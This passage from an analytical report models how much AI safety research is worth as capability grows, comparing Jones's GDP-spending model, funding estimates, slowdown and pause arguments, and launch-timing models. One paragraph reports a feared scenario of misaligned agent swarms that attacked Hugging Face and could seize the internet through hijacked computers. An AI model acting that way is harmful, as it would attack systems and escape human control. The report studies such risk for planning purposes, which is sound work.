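The 122 is the discounted value of the average person's remaining life when the danger arrives, measured in years of today's consumption. The last term is included because consumption becomes more valuable as people give up more of it. The solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

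In the January 2025 draft, Jones also reports 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was optimal in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was optimal in 33%, mainly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. All of these results leave out the value of future generations. Including as many future people as are alive today raises the main result from 15.8% to 29.5%.

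In the model, AI progress can raise incomes but does not affect δ0, φ or ξ. Spending a year's GDP therefore removes half the removable risk, however capable AI becomes.

### Jones's model with a proportional requirement

The third column of the table assumes that the spending needed to halve the removable risk is proportional to capability, rather than fixed. If AI is m times as capable when the danger arrives as it was at the level ξ describes, we divide A by m and solve the same equation, with no other changes. The last column also assumes that the risk with no spending grows in proportion to capability.

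| Capability when the danger arrives (m) | Best share of GDP, fixed difficulty | Proportional difficulty | Proportional difficulty and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 7.8% | 31% |
| 4 | 15.8% | 1.5% | 34% |
| 5 | 15.8% | 0% | 37% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 0% | 43% |

With proportional difficulty alone, the best share to spend falls slowly at first and then drops quickly to zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar pays for itself, which requires A × φδ0 × 122 to be above 1. This product is 4.23 in the main case, so the best amount to spend is zero once difficulty has risen more than 4.23-fold. The cut-off is sharp because the first dollar is always the most productive under the exponential form. Under a success function where early work makes later work more effective, a country might still gain from a large programme when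 a small one would be useless.

Easier problems also call for less spending. If halving the removable risk took half as much money, the best share would be 13.3%, and if it took a tenth as much, the best share would be 5.2%. The best share peaks at 15.9%, so the difficulty in Jones's main case is almost exactly the one that justifies the most spending.

The result therefore depends heavily on how far capability rises over the ten years. Growth of 15.5% a year is enough to pass the 4.23-fold mark. Capability headcount grows about twice that fast, and training compute, at fivefold a year, would pass the mark in 11 months. But this growth changes the result only if ξ describes today's AI. If ξ describes the systems that will exist in ten years, it already includes the growth, and the result remains 15.8%. Jones does not tie ξ to any level of capability.

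The simulations cover part of this uncertainty because they draw ξ uniformly between 0 and 0.99. About 13% of the draws make the problem at least five times harder than in the main case, but only 0.7% make it at least a hundred times harder. If difficulty grows in proportion to training compute, it would rise 125-fold in three years.

The last column reverses the result because it assumes that more capable AI is more dangerous as well as harder to make safe, so each bit of risk reduction is worth more. At m = 10 the unprotected risk is 10%, in line with the surveys of AI researchers that Jones cites. Required spending then grows slightly faster than capability, since a country has to remove a larger risk at a higher price. So a model whose published answer is 15.8% gives anything from 0 to 43%, depending on two slopes that it leaves out. As long as the risk is far from its ceiling, the last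 column seems more plausible than the third, because the third assumes that stronger AI is harder to make safe but no more dangerous.

### Basis points per dollar

Other estimates directly give the amount by which a unit of work would reduce risk, without modeling the risk itself. Funders need such a figure to compare AI safety with other causes, as Rethink Priorities did when it compared existential-risk work with animal welfare and global health. The reduction is usually measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

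In Cook and Corlouer's model, each extra dollar achieves much less as total funding grows. They assumed that funders had about $4 billion for AI risk. An extra $400 million raised their measure of success, a discounted probability, from 31.7% to 33.2%, or about 0.4 basis points per million dollars. The gain per million is about 0.8 basis points between $400 million and $2 billion of total funding, and about 0.08 between $6 billion and $40 billion.

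A guess at how many basis points of risk a given sum would remove also implies a requirement, and often two. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders had spent about $365 million on AI risk by 2022. Suppose someone guesses that another million dollars would reduce the risk by one basis point. Under the logistic function with k = 1, that guess is right if the spending required for even odds is either 25 times the $365 million or one twenty-fifth of it.

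| Requirement for even odds | Chance of success | Value of $1 million now (basis points) | Value if the requirement rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.3 billion | 3.8% | 1 | 0.11 |
| $14 million | 96% | 1 | 5.6 |

A pessimist and an optimist could therefore agree on an estimate of one basis point and be wrong in opposite directions if they kept using it as AI improved. To tell which way the estimate will move, readers also need to know the chance of success it assumes.

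The Global Priorities Project proposed a model of the marginal value of AI safety work that would allow for diminishing returns and for uncertainty about when human-level AI arrives. Its simple 2015 online calculator takes as inputs the total risk from advanced AI, the size of the safety field by the time such AI exists, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the field would avert. With a 10% risk, a field of 10,000 people and a share of 5%, logarithmic returns imply that one more person lowers the risk by about 0.7 in a million.

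The difficulty parameter here is the share averted by a doubling, as in Hazem's estimate. The calculator has users estimate the risk after allowing for all the safety work that will be done, so their estimates could also hide a rising requirement. The method builds on *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which argues for doing work early, other things being equal, because returns diminish and more people will join later. Neither reason depends on the shape of the requirement curve, though a low transfer share would be a reason to wait.

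The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models to compare recruitment programmes. They measure research-years, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic, and don't estimate the effect on risk. Converting research-years into basis points of risk would need strong assumptions about how research affects the outcome. Research-years are enough for choosing between two programmes that produce similar research at similar times, because the amount of safety effort required is the same for both and cancels out.

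The transfer share doesn't cancel out of a comparison between programmes that produce research at different times. The models treat research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, because early researchers can shape a fast-growing field. At that rate, one research-year now is worth about six in eight years' time. Someone who thinks the important work needs stronger AI systems might instead treat research as 20% more valuable for each year of delay, which would make a research-year now worth about a quarter of one in eight years. Student programmes look much better at the second rate because their research comes later. The discount rate therefore stands in for a transfer share, but none of the models derives it from one.

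### The models compared

| Estimate | Formula | What stands for difficulty | Does the requirement depend on capability? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | Risk = 50% − 1% × years | The 50 years needed | Not explicitly; any rise is hidden in the yearly rate | Delay helps if other risks add less than about 1 point a year |
| Dickens | Log-normal chance that total spending is enough | Median spending required | No | Spend about 3% of capital a year near a 2050 median date, 5% if AGI is a decade away |
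| Cook and Corlouer | Logistic in preparedness minus a constant | Chance of success if AGI arrived now, and the slope l | No, but research becomes outdated and influence gets dearer | Spend at least 5% of capital a year, in some cases up to 35% |
| Jones | Removable risk falls exponentially with spending | ξ, the share of removable risk that a year of GDP eliminates, and φ | No | 15.8% of GDP a year in the main case, at least 1% in most simulations |
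| Global Priorities Project calculator | Total risk × share averted by doubling the field, spread over the field | Share averted by a doubling | Only through the user's estimate of total risk | Depends on the user's answers |
| Hazem | Each doubling of research cuts risk by 5% | The 5% | No | One early-career researcher does as much good as about $5 million a year to global health |
| Center for AI Safety | Adjusted research-years per dollar | None | No, though the discount rate could reflect it | Ranks recruitment programmes |

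## The marginal value of research under each curve

Published estimates use different formulas and units, so comparing them can't show how much of their disagreement comes from the requirement curve. A calculation that changes only the exponent b can isolate the curve's effect.

Suppose capability starts at C = 1, where one unit of safety effort gives even odds of avoiding catastrophe, so required effort is R = C^b. Capability then grows to 100 and safety effort to 10. A unit might be 1,000 researcher-years, for a field total of 10,000. The success function is logistic with k = 1.

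If b = 1, the requirement is 100 and the chance of success is 10/(10 + 100), or 9.1%. The marginal value is p(1 − p)/S, which is 0.091 × 0.909 / 10 = 0.0083. Another unit of work raises the chance of success by about 0.8 percentage points, or 8.3 in a million for each researcher-year. The same steps give the other rows.

| Exponent b | Requirement R | Effort ratio S/R | Chance of success p | p(1 − p) | Marginal value per unit |
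|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 91% | 0.083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.083 | 0.0083 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0098 | 0.0010 |

The marginal value of research is highest when effort equals the amount required. Raising b from 0 to 0.5 makes the problem harder and triples the value of another unit of research, because success goes from nearly assured to uncertain. Raising b from 0.5 to 1 cuts that value to a third, because effort is then far below the requirement.

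Research is always most valuable at the exponent where safety effort grows just enough to keep up with the effort required. Here that exponent is 0.5, because safety effort grew tenfold while capability grew a hundredfold, and ten is the square root of a hundred. If safety effort had also grown a hundredfold, the peak would be at b = 1.

The next unit has the same value in the rows for b = 0 and b = 1, but a large programme does not. Forty more units would raise the chance of success by 7 percentage points if b is 0 (from 91% to 98%) and by 24 if b is 1 (from 9% to 33%). If b is 0.5, the gain is 33 points, and if b is 1.5, it is 4 points.

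*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* describes the low end of the curve, where success is very unlikely. In this dialogue, an investor asks a security expert to help a careless start-up, and the expert puts the odds against success at a million to one. Good advice might quintuple the chance, to 200,000 to one against, which still rounds to 0%. The expert says a project with a 15% chance would be worth trying to improve. This is consistent with the logistic formula, since the term p(1 − p) is about 0.13 at a 15% chance, half its maximum, and about 0.000001 at a million to one against.

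### Other success functions

The table repeats the calculation with different assumptions about how effort turns into success. In the log-uniform columns, the probability distribution for the true requirement is uniform on a logarithmic scale over a range centred on R.

| Exponent b | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 | Log-uniform, R/1,000 to 1,000R | Log-uniform, R/30 to 30R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0091 | 0.0083 | 0.0003 | 0.0072 | 0.015 |
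| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.0072 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.0091 | 0.0083 | 0.0003 | 0.0072 | 0.015 |
| 1.5 | 0.0041 | 0.0010 | 0.0000003 | 0.0072 | 0 |

The highest marginal value of research is three times the lowest when k = 0.5 and 250,000 times the lowest when k = 3. When k = 3, research has much value at only one of the four exponents.

A low k has precedent. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to safety compute to the power α, divided by performance to the power θ. Performance is proportional to the compute spent on it to the power β. Combining these gives the logistic function used here, with k = α and b = θβ/α. Their main example sets α and β to 0.5, so k is 0.5 and b equals θ. They chose these values for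 illustration and say that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They also show that increasing both kinds of compute in the same proportion makes AI safer only if α is greater than θβ, which is the same as b being below 1.

Hirshleifer shows that, for the same function, returns diminish from the first unit of effort if k is 1 or less. If k is above 1, each unit is worth more than the last until the chance of success reaches (k − 1)/2k, which is one third when k is 3. With b at 1 and k at 3, the next unit is worth 0.0003 at the field's present 10 units of effort, and its value rises to a peak of 0.0084 at about 79 units. If other people do that work, a funder's own contribution becomes 28 times as valuable. With k at 1, other people's work can only make it less valuable.

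The marginal value of research falls as the field's effort grows, and b determines how fast. Doubling the effort from 10 to 20 units cuts the marginal value by 73% if b is 0, by 56% if b is 0.5, by 16% if b is 1 and by 2% if b is 1.5. The usual advice to favour neglected problems therefore matters most to people who think the required effort is low. If the field has done only a hundredth of what it needs, one more researcher is worth about the same whether the total effort so far is 10 units or 20.

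The first log-uniform column has the same value for every exponent, although the chance of success falls from 67% at b = 0 to 17% at b = 1.5. This is Cotton-Barratt's result for effort inside the plausible range. With the narrower range, even the easiest version of the problem at b = 1.5 takes 33 units, so an eleventh unit would not raise the chance of success.

In Hirshleifer's difference form, only the gap between effort and requirement counts, so the marginal value of research is not symmetric between easy and hard problems. With the slope of 0.2 from the earlier contest example, another unit of effort is worth 0.024 if b is 0, 0.05 if b is 0.5 and practically nothing if b is 1. Effort exceeds the requirement by 9 units when b is 0 and falls short by 90 when b is 1. These two cases are symmetric in the ratio form because effort and requirement differ by a factor of ten in both.

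### A step, with only some work carrying over

For a requirement that jumps, suppose it stays at 1 until capability reaches 30 and then rises to either 10 or 100. Researchers did five of their ten units before the jump, and only the transfer share of those five still counts. With k = 1:

| Requirement after the jump | Transfer share | Units that count | Chance of success | Value of a unit done after the jump | Value of a unit done before it |
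|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 9 | 47% | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 6 | 38% | 0.039 | 0.0078 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 9 | 8% | 0.0084 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 6 | 6% | 0.0089 | 0.0018 |

If all the work carries over, a jump to 10 gives the same marginal value as a smooth curve with b = 0.5, because only the requirement at the current level matters. With a low transfer share, each early unit counts for less, but the units that do count are scarcer, so each is worth more. This scarcity effect mostly disappears with k = 3, where for a jump to 10 and a transfer share of 0.2, a unit done after the jump is worth 0.073, compared with 0.075 if everything carried over.

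### Uncertainty about the exponent

Nobody knows b, so a funder has to average. With k = 1 and equal weight on each of the four exponents, the average marginal value is

(0.0083 + 0.025 + 0.0083 + 0.0010) / 4 = 0.011

About 59% of this average comes from b = 0.5, 19% each from b = 0 and b = 1, and 2% from b = 1.5. With k = 3, the average is 0.019, and 99% of it comes from b = 0.5.

It is tempting to average the exponents first and do the calculation once. The mean of the four is 0.75, which gives a requirement of 32 and a value of 0.018, about 70% too high. Other shortcuts go wrong by different amounts:

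| What the funder averages | Result, k = 1 | Result, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The four marginal values (correct) | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| The four exponents | 0.018 | 0.0089 |
| The four requirements | 0.0034 | 0.00001 |
| The four chances of success | 0.024 | 0.070 |

Using the average exponent, 0.75, overestimates the marginal value of research when k is 1 and underestimates it when k is 3. Plotted against the exponent b, marginal value forms a hump that peaks at 0.5. When k is 1, the hump is broad, so marginal value is still high at 0.75, but two of the four possible exponents are further down the hump and one is almost at the bottom. When k is 3, the hump is narrow, so marginal value is much lower at 0.75 than at the peak, where one of the four possible exponents lies.

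Averaging the requirements doesn't work because the largest one mostly determines the mean. The mean is 278, much higher than the requirement in three of the four cases.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses two puzzles to show why averaging the chances of success fails. A coin flip decides whether a player gets an almost impossible puzzle that pays $1,000 or a trivial one that pays $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about half, which suggests that the game is worth $250. It is actually worth about $1, because the big prize comes only with the puzzle that almost nobody can solve. Similarly, research is valuable only where success and failure both have a fair chance. Success is likely in a world where b is 0 and unlikely in one where b is 1.5, so neither world meets that condition. The 38% average chance of success makes it look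 as though every world does.

The post warns more generally that a single estimate of difficulty tends to exaggerate the chance that extra work makes the difference. This is true when the estimate is close to the effort the field will make, but the k = 3 column shows that other estimates can understate that chance.

A funder who is pessimistic about b should still consider the less likely, easier cases. With k = 1, someone who puts 90% on b = 1.5 and 10% on b = 0.5 gets an average of 0.0034, and 74% of that comes from b = 0.5. Research that would help only in the easier world may therefore be the better choice.

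This effect is stronger in longer projections. If capability grows to 10,000 and safety effort to 100, b = 0.5 still gives even odds, but the other exponents give odds much further from even. With equal weights and k = 1, b = 0.5 then supplies 93% of the average marginal value, up from 59%.

Four evenly weighted exponents represent real uncertainty only crudely, which matters when k is high. With k = 3, raising the field's effort from 10 units to about 32 cuts the average value more than thirteenfold, from 0.019 to 0.0014. The drop is that steep only because 10 units exactly matches one of the four requirements and 32 lies between two of them.

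Spreading belief evenly over every exponent from 0 to 1.5 removes this artefact. At 10 units of effort, the average marginal value is then 0.013 with k = 1 and 0.014 with k = 3. Because the requirement is 100^b, an even spread over b is also an even spread over the logarithm of a requirement between 1 and 1,000. The log-uniform formula gives 1/(10 × ln 1,000), which is also 0.014. Anyone unsure about the exponent across a range this wide will therefore get close to the log-uniform answer, whichever success function they use. The exponent then matters only through the width of the range and whether the field's effort lies inside it.

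### Which inputs matter, and which anyone can observe

The marginal value of research depends heavily on the exponent b. With k = 1, raising b from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts that value 25-fold. The scale of the requirement, a, matters just as much when capability grows a hundredfold, because a tenfold error in a then has the same effect as an error of 0.5 in b. With further growth, b matters more relative to a.

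Raising the steepness k from 1 to 3 triples the marginal value of research where effort equals the requirement, and cuts it 28-fold where the two differ by a factor of ten.

None of these three can be read directly from today's data. Experiments on classifiers and oversight games give exponents only for narrow tasks, measured on particular scales of capability. The absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence about a, since weak systems could hardly have caused one whatever the requirement was. Economists who study contests can try to estimate k from the outcomes of many battles or matches, but even then Jia and colleagues list serious difficulties, including poor data, the difficulty of telling rival functions apart, and the sides choosing their efforts in response to the odds. AI developers may get only one outcome, and if it went badly, nobody could use it for the next estimate.

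It is also unclear what k measures. In this report, k has mostly stood for how precisely people know the requirement, which research into the difficulty of alignment could improve. Jia and colleagues describe another interpretation, in which k measures how noisy the contest is, and a low k means luck decides much of the result. If luck matters, even someone who knew the requirement exactly would have to use a lower k, and more study of the problem could not raise it.

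The transfer share can be observed only after the next tier arrives. The field's effort so far is the best-known input, at least in researcher-years, and misestimating it by a factor of two changes the marginal value by less than a factor of four in every case above with k = 1.

All these figures also hold capability fixed while safety effort rises. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model in which competing companies respond to a safety breakthrough by deploying more capable and riskier systems, which can cancel the whole benefit. The effect is smaller if companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they have no room to respond. Under the first section's assumption that 1% more safety effort raises capability by 0.3%, the marginal value with k = 1 stays at 0.0083 for b = 0 but falls to 0.021 for b = 0.5, to 0.0058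 for b = 1 and to 0.0005 for b = 1.5, so the values for b = 0 and b = 1 no longer match. In the web app's model, a safety improvement can raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind that result too restrictive to apply in practice.

The value of safety research also depends on the starting level of risk, even if the curve stays the same. Gan's plan of starting with a high safety share cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the same plan cuts it to 14%. The plan removes about half of the cumulative hazard in both cases, but the benefit is 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. Forecasters' estimates of the starting risk differ by at least the gap between 25% and 75%, and no measurement of safety research could settle that disagreement.

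## Decisions that reverse when the curve changes

A funder can often choose well even when their estimate of marginal value is off by a factor of three. Other decisions depend on the direction of an effect, such as whether faster progress raises or lowers the risk, or whether waiting helps. That direction can change with the shape of the requirement curve and with whether safety effort grows alongside capability or on its own schedule.

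### Speeding up or slowing down

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. If the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, each level of technology adds its hazard rate times the time spent there to the total hazard, so moving twice as fast halves the total. Staying at a dangerous level eventually makes catastrophe certain. In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.1% a year, and a leap that skips ten years of progress raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

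The argument carries over to AI if safety effort is always a fixed share of capability effort. For any requirement exponent b, the effort ratio at each level of capability is then the same however fast developers get there, so slowing down only adds time at risk. But if b is above 1, the ratio keeps falling and catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster progress only brings it sooner.

The recommendation reverses if safety effort depends on the date instead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policies and tools improve on their own schedule, so the hazard is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. The chance of survival is about 14% if technology grows as the square root of time, and zero if it grows as time to the power of 1.5. In general, if safety effort depends only on the date and b is above 0, slower capability growth means a lower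 hazard at every date.

Speed can still help if the danger ends once AI reaches a certain level, as in Gan's scenario. Slowing development by 1% makes each level last 1% longer, which adds 1% to the hazard at that level. But the level also arrives later, after more safety research. At Gan's rate of learning, the extra research outweighs the longer exposure for any level that arrives after about 12 months. Most of the danger in that scenario comes after month 15, so slowing down lowers the total risk. If each doubling of safety research cut the hazard by only 5%, and the field grew 21% a year, the cut-off would be about 70 years and faster development would be safer.

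Step risk, the hazard from making new advances, weakens the case for speed. Suppose this hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Faster progress then lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1, because running two dangerous experiments at once is then riskier than running them one after the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy raises this cut-off above 1, because people sacrifice more for safety when progress is fast. But their model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at the same time, which fits monitoring wastewater for new diseases better than safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

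With both kinds of risk, the safest speed lies in between. If state hazard is s a year and step hazard is c times the square of the speed, total risk is lowest at a speed of √(s/c), so a fourfold rise in state hazard doubles the safest speed. In a newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest speed is above zero whenever there is any state risk. They write in the abstract that this speed "may easily be high", and they see no trade-off between consumption and safety at lower speeds.

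Their result is about speeding up every technology together, so it doesn't support speeding up AI capability while safety research stays at its old pace. Speeding up safety research alone lowers the hazard for any ζ and b, as long as it doesn't also speed up capability.

### An extra year or two

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing capability progress. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

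Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. He compares doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In the step model's terms, he thinks the transfer share was close to zero then and is high now.

The table uses the logistic success function to show how the extra time changes the risk. It assumes that the risk would otherwise be 50% and that the same dangerous system arrives, only later.

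| Extra time | Risk if safety effort grows 21% a year, k = 1 | Same, k = 3 | Risk if safety effort doubles each year, k = 1 | Same, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 45% | 36% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 years | 41% | 24% | 20% | 1.5% |

At the field's recent growth rate, two years would bring a moderate improvement. A large improvement would require much faster growth in safety effort, or a problem whose difficulty people already know fairly well.

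Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on safety research. The logistic function partly supports this. Cutting a 50% risk to 1% at 21% growth would take 24 years with k = 1 and 8 years with k = 3. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, since the US lead over China is much shorter than the time needed.

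In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, and proposes legal speed limits instead. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for capability research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this wait hopelessly short. If six more generations of models remain, as Häggström supposes, the waits add up to 12 weeks. At Gan's rate of learning, 12 weeks of safety research would cut later hazard by about a fifth.

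Even a full pause may not remove the danger at once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm is above the safe level. If that gap equals a year of full-speed progress, and the safe level rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability, the firms must pause for two years before the hazard reaches zero.

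The firms may also refuse to pause. Two tied firms do better staying at the safe level forever than racing forever if the effective hazard of racing is above (1 − g) times the growth rate of profits at full speed, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. With g at one half and profits growing 20% a year, the cut-off is 10% a year. If the hazard is below the cut-off, no equilibrium based on the firms' current positions keeps them at the safe level permanently. Faster safety progress lowers the cut-off, so safety research makes voluntary restraint easier. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as capability, because each firm expects the other to race.

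### How long to wait before launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence today with waiting for it to become safer, considering only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. The paper assumes that a successful launch would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only alternative were never to launch, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone were below 97%.

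Waiting is often better than launching immediately, but Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because a short wait is enough when progress is very fast and waiting is pointless when progress is very slow.

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, is about humanity's survival instead. Waiting exposes humanity to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing at the same proportional rate as those dangers are reducing humanity's chance of survival.

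The two approaches use similar mathematics but very different death rates. The table starts from a 50% risk that falls by a constant percentage each year. The middle column uses Bostrom's figures for life expectancy, and the last column uses Binder's condition with other dangers set at 0.1% a year.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
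| 0.1% | None | Almost none |
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 64 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 21 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3 years |

Both columns rise and then fall, but the longest wait is about ten years for people now alive and more than a century for humanity's survival. At a 50% starting risk, waiting is worthwhile for people now alive only if the risk falls more than about 2.3% a year, while for humanity's survival the threshold is 0.1% a year. Whose interests count therefore matters more than the speed of safety progress. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

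The yearly fall in risk depends on the requirement curve, because capability may keep growing during the wait. With the logistic function, Binder's condition says to launch when

risk = m / (k × growth rate of the effort ratio)

where m is the yearly hazard from other dangers. Suppose safety effort grows 21% a year and capability 35%, as in the headcount estimates, with k = 1 and m = 0.1%. If b is 0, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.5%, after about 28 years. If b is 0.5, the effort ratio improves more slowly, and the best plan is to launch at 2.5% after about 91 years. Above about 0.63, the ratio barely improves or gets worse, and launching at once is better than waiting. Nobody should expect these growth rates to last for 91 years, but the reversal doesn't depend on that.

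This reversal disappears if developers freeze capability while they wait, because the effort ratio then improves at the same rate for every b. Waiting without a freeze helps as much only if the requirement is fixed. If the requirement rises with capability, a freeze is better unless it stops researchers from building the systems they need to study.

Bostrom thinks such a system may be worth building first. In many settings, he thinks the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, because safety progress should be fastest just after researchers get the real system to test (Mindplex, *Bostrom on AI development*, 2026). The plan assumes that little earlier safety work transfers to the real system and that developers can hold the finished system safely. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

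### Spending now or saving for later

If all the danger comes at one moment, the requirement at that moment is the same whether a funder spends now or later. The exponent b affects how much a unit of work is worth but not the best time to do it. The best time depends on the return on savings, the price of research, and the share of today's research that will still count toward the requirement.

A dollar saved for five years at 5% grows to $1.28. If 80% of today's research will still be useful then, spending now is better only if the cost of useful research will rise by more than about 10% a year. If only 20% will still be useful, the cost has to rise by more than 45% a year. AI tools may make research cheaper instead, which favours saving. But spending some capital every year makes sense under every curve because the first dollars in any year achieve the most, which is partly why Cook and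 Corlouer recommend it over waiting.

When the danger builds up over time, early research also protects at every later stage, so Gan favours a high safety share at the start. In growth models such as Aschenbrenner's, safety's share instead rises as society gets richer. Gan gives three reasons for the difference: a limit on lost customer services counts a service the same at every date, the danger ends when development ends, and learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount.

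The third reason is the most fragile, because if learning depends on the amount of compute, a laboratory whose compute doubles every six months can learn more by waiting. Knowledge gained in month 15 of Gan's scenario protects against three quarters of the total hazard, so waiting until then would be worthwhile if the same sacrifice by customers produced at least a third more knowledge.

### General or tier-specific research

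Some research, such as a filter for one model's known weaknesses, helps only with the next tier of capability. Other research, such as a way to read any model's goals, might help with every tier, but less than the first kind would with the next one. The better choice depends on how much the required safety effort rises after the next tier and how much work other people will have done by then.

Suppose the next tier needs 100 units of research for even odds, a later tier needs 1,000, and humanity has to get through both. Researchers have already done 100 units that count at both tiers. With k = 1 and independent risks, one more unit of research specific to the next tier raises the chance of getting through that tier by 0.5% of its current value. A unit of general research that worked equally well there would also raise the chance of getting through the later tier by 0.9% of its current value.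 General research is therefore the better choice if it is at least 35% as effective as specific research at each tier.

If other people will have done 1,000 units of research before the later tier arrives, one more unit adds little there, and general research has to be 91% as effective at the next tier as research aimed only at that tier. If the danger ends after the next tier, or the requirement never rises again, general research has no advantage. A funder who expects a steep curve and few later researchers should prefer general work. No one has measured how effective the two kinds of research are relative to each other, and researchers may not be able to tell in advance which of their results are general. Work that is equally good at the next tier and also counts at later ones is the better choice under any curve.

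### Safety research or restraint

Withholding one unit of capability effort does as much good as adding b × S/C units of safety effort. Withholding is therefore better at the margin when b is above C/S. At Anthropic, safety gets 6% of research compute, which makes C/S about 16. Almost every value of b in this literature is far below 16, so another unit of safety research does more good than withholding a unit of capability research.

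The exception is a problem that hardly responds to safety effort, such as the earlier case where doubling the effort cut failures by only 5% and b was 27. In that case, withholding a unit of capability effort does 1.7 times as much good as adding a unit of safety effort. People who call for a halt because alignment research is making little progress are implicitly claiming something like this. Restraint also does more good relative to added safety effort as safety spending rises. If safety got five times as much as capability, restraint would be the better option whenever b exceeded 0.2.

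These comparisons leave out time and what customers lose. A laboratory that wants more compute for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research, and Gan's model compares the loss to customers in each case. The direct gain in safety is the same either way. Taking compute from capability research also slows development, which affects risk and delays the point at which the laboratory finishes development and can give its research compute to customers.

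At full speed, Gan's laboratory gives 45% of its compute to customers. If all the compute freed at the end could serve customers, their share would rise to 95%. They would then benefit from an early finish, so the extra safety compute should come from their share. If none of the freed compute could serve customers, their share would stay at 45% and delay would hurt them little, so the safety compute should come from capability research instead. The better choice switches when the customers' final share is 63.5%.

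Evidence about which case is realistic is mixed. In a filing that Gan cites, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" but also warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs. Chips built for training, for example, might not work well for answering customers.

The threshold also rises with the size of the sacrifice. It is 63.5% if customers give up at most 11.5% of the services they would get during development. If they give up 34.5%, it is 106.5%, which is impossible, so capability research should be worthwhile whatever happens to the freed compute. The same is true if research already takes more than about 64% of compute, as Anthropic's accounts suggest it may.

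Slowing capability research also looks better if much safety progress needs no dedicated compute, because the extra months alone then add to what researchers know. The case for slowing down is therefore stronger when researchers can meet the safety requirement by studying deployed models, and the case for moving compute from customers to safety research is stronger when they need large experiments.

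The amount of safety work matters more than where its resources come from. With the smaller sacrifice, taking all of them from customers leaves the risk within one percentage point of the lowest risk under any rule Gan tested, including rules that also cut capability research. If the danger continued after development ended, finishing early would mean more time with the most dangerous models, so slowing capability research would probably be better.

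### Safety work and bolder deployment

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, an effect economists call risk compensation. AI developers might do the same by releasing more capable systems when safety research makes their release less risky.

Suppose a developer chooses how capable a system to deploy, and its gain, if nothing goes wrong, is proportional to capability. With the logistic success function, raising capability by 1% raises that gain by 1% and lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by kb(1 − p)%. The developer's best choice balances the two, which leaves

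risk = 1 − p = 1/(kb)

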